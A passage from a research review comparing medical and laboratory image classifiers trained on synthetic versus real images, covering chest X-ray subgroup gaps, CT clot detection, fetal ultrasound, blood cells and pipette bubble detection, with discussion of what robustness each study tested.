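Moroianu and colleagues measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a classifier labels as having no finding. For classifiers trained only on real data, this share differed by 61 percentage points between the best and worst age and sex groups on MIMIC-CXR. Pretraining on synthetic data reduced the gap to 52 points, and classifiers trained only on synthetic data had the smallest gaps. Other measures improved less consistently. On PadChest, the AUROC gap between age and sex groups rose slightly after pretraining, from 0.295 to 0.315.

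In fine-tuning experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, CompDiff had a median advantage over RoentGen-v2 in all ten groups defined by sex, race or age, but the advantage was only 0.003 to 0.008. The result for Hispanic patients in MIMIC-CXR is very uncertain because one diagnosis appeared in only two of them.

Generated X-rays may be more useful for testing in such small groups. Ibrahim and colleagues used them to estimate the AUROC of a classifier trained on real X-rays. In the nine rarest groups, the average error was 0.023 with CompDiff images and 0.074 with the few real test images available. In the nine largest groups, real images were clearly better, with an error of 0.010, compared with 0.038 for CompDiff images.

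### CT, ultrasound and blood cells

Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues made a more even comparison in *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026), with 38,000 real or 38,000 generated CT images showing whether a patient had a blood clot in the lung. Their generator does not use text. An encoder turns each real image into 512 numbers. The program then draws new sets of numbers resembling those of patients with or without a clot, rejects any too close to a real patient's, and uses a diffusion model to turn the rest into images.

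On real patients, AUROC was 0.862 after training on generated images, 0.872 after training on real ones and 0.865 after training on a mixture. The differences were small but statistically significant.

Two studies of fetal ultrasound support pretraining on synthetic images. In *Enhancing Fetal Plane Classification Accuracy with Data Augmentation Using Diffusion Models*, Tian, Young and colleagues (2025) pretrained six classifiers on up to 60,000 generated images and then fine-tuned them on real ones. This gave higher accuracy than training on real images alone, especially for classes with few images. *A Foundational EDM2-Based Generative Model for High-Resolution Synthetic Fetal Ultrasound Imaging* (2026) reports 93.36% accuracy after such pretraining and 92.32% with real images alone.

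In *CytoDiff* (2025), a study of blood cells, classifiers trained only on generated images beat those trained on a mixture of real and generated images. Because some classes had as few as 16 real images, the researchers put generated images in the test set too. They acknowledge that this may favour synthetic-only training, so the result is weak evidence about performance on real blood cell images.

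### Air bubbles in a laboratory robot's pipette

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs*, trained a classifier to detect air bubbles in a laboratory robot's pipette tips. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) to edit real photographs of the tips, prompting it to change only the liquid and its bubbles and to keep the tip, background and camera angle the same. Even the training set containing only generated images therefore drew on real photographs of the task.

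Each training set had 2,240 images, and the test set had 480 real photographs:

| Generated images | Real photographs | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,240 | 99.58% | 2 |
| 560 | 1,680 | 99.58% | 2 |
| 1,120 | 1,120 | 99.38% | 3 |
| 1,680 | 560 | 99.17% | 4 |
| 2,240 | 0 | 85.03% | about 72 |

When up to 75% of the training images were generated, the classifier made at most two extra errors, which could easily be chance. The classifier trained only on generated images was clearly worse. It missed a tenth of the bubbles, and a sixth of its detections were false.

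The experiment does not show that the generated images helped, because it did not include a classifier trained only on the 560 photographs. The task may be simple enough to learn from those photographs alone. At the speeds Liu and colleagues report, the robot could take 560 photographs in about two and a half hours.

Accuracy fell surprisingly far, given that the generator was supposed to change only the liquid. The generated bubbles may look wrong, or the generator may have subtly redrawn the whole picture. Filtering the images could also have contributed. A classifier discarded generated images when it did not confirm their intended label, which removed mistakes but probably also difficult examples.

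### Which kinds of robustness the studies tested

All the test photographs of pipettes were taken with the same robot and camera, and against the same black backdrop, as the real training photographs. The study shows how many real photographs can be replaced by generated images in that setting, but not whether the classifier would work in another laboratory. Liu and colleagues leave calibration and changes of setting to future work.

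The chest X-ray studies are more informative because they include outside hospitals. But a new hospital changes the scanner, the patients and often the labelling method at once, so these tests cannot isolate the scanner's effect. Ibrahim and colleagues call for tests on more scanners and institutions. Their study and that of Moroianu and colleagues measure how well classifiers rank patients and how this varies between groups, but not whether the predicted risks are accurate.

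None of these studies tested its synthetic-only classifiers on common corruptions or adversarial perturbations, the two areas where synthetic-only models did worst on ImageNet. The multimodal study used Nano Banana to add shadows and other patterns to real eye images, but only to test VisionFM. One moderately strong pattern lowered VisionFM's average confidence in the correct diagnosis from 0.996 to 0.822 for one disease. The same edited images could also test classifiers trained on generated images. Added noise would be a particularly relevant test for CT, because scans at lower radiation doses are noisier.
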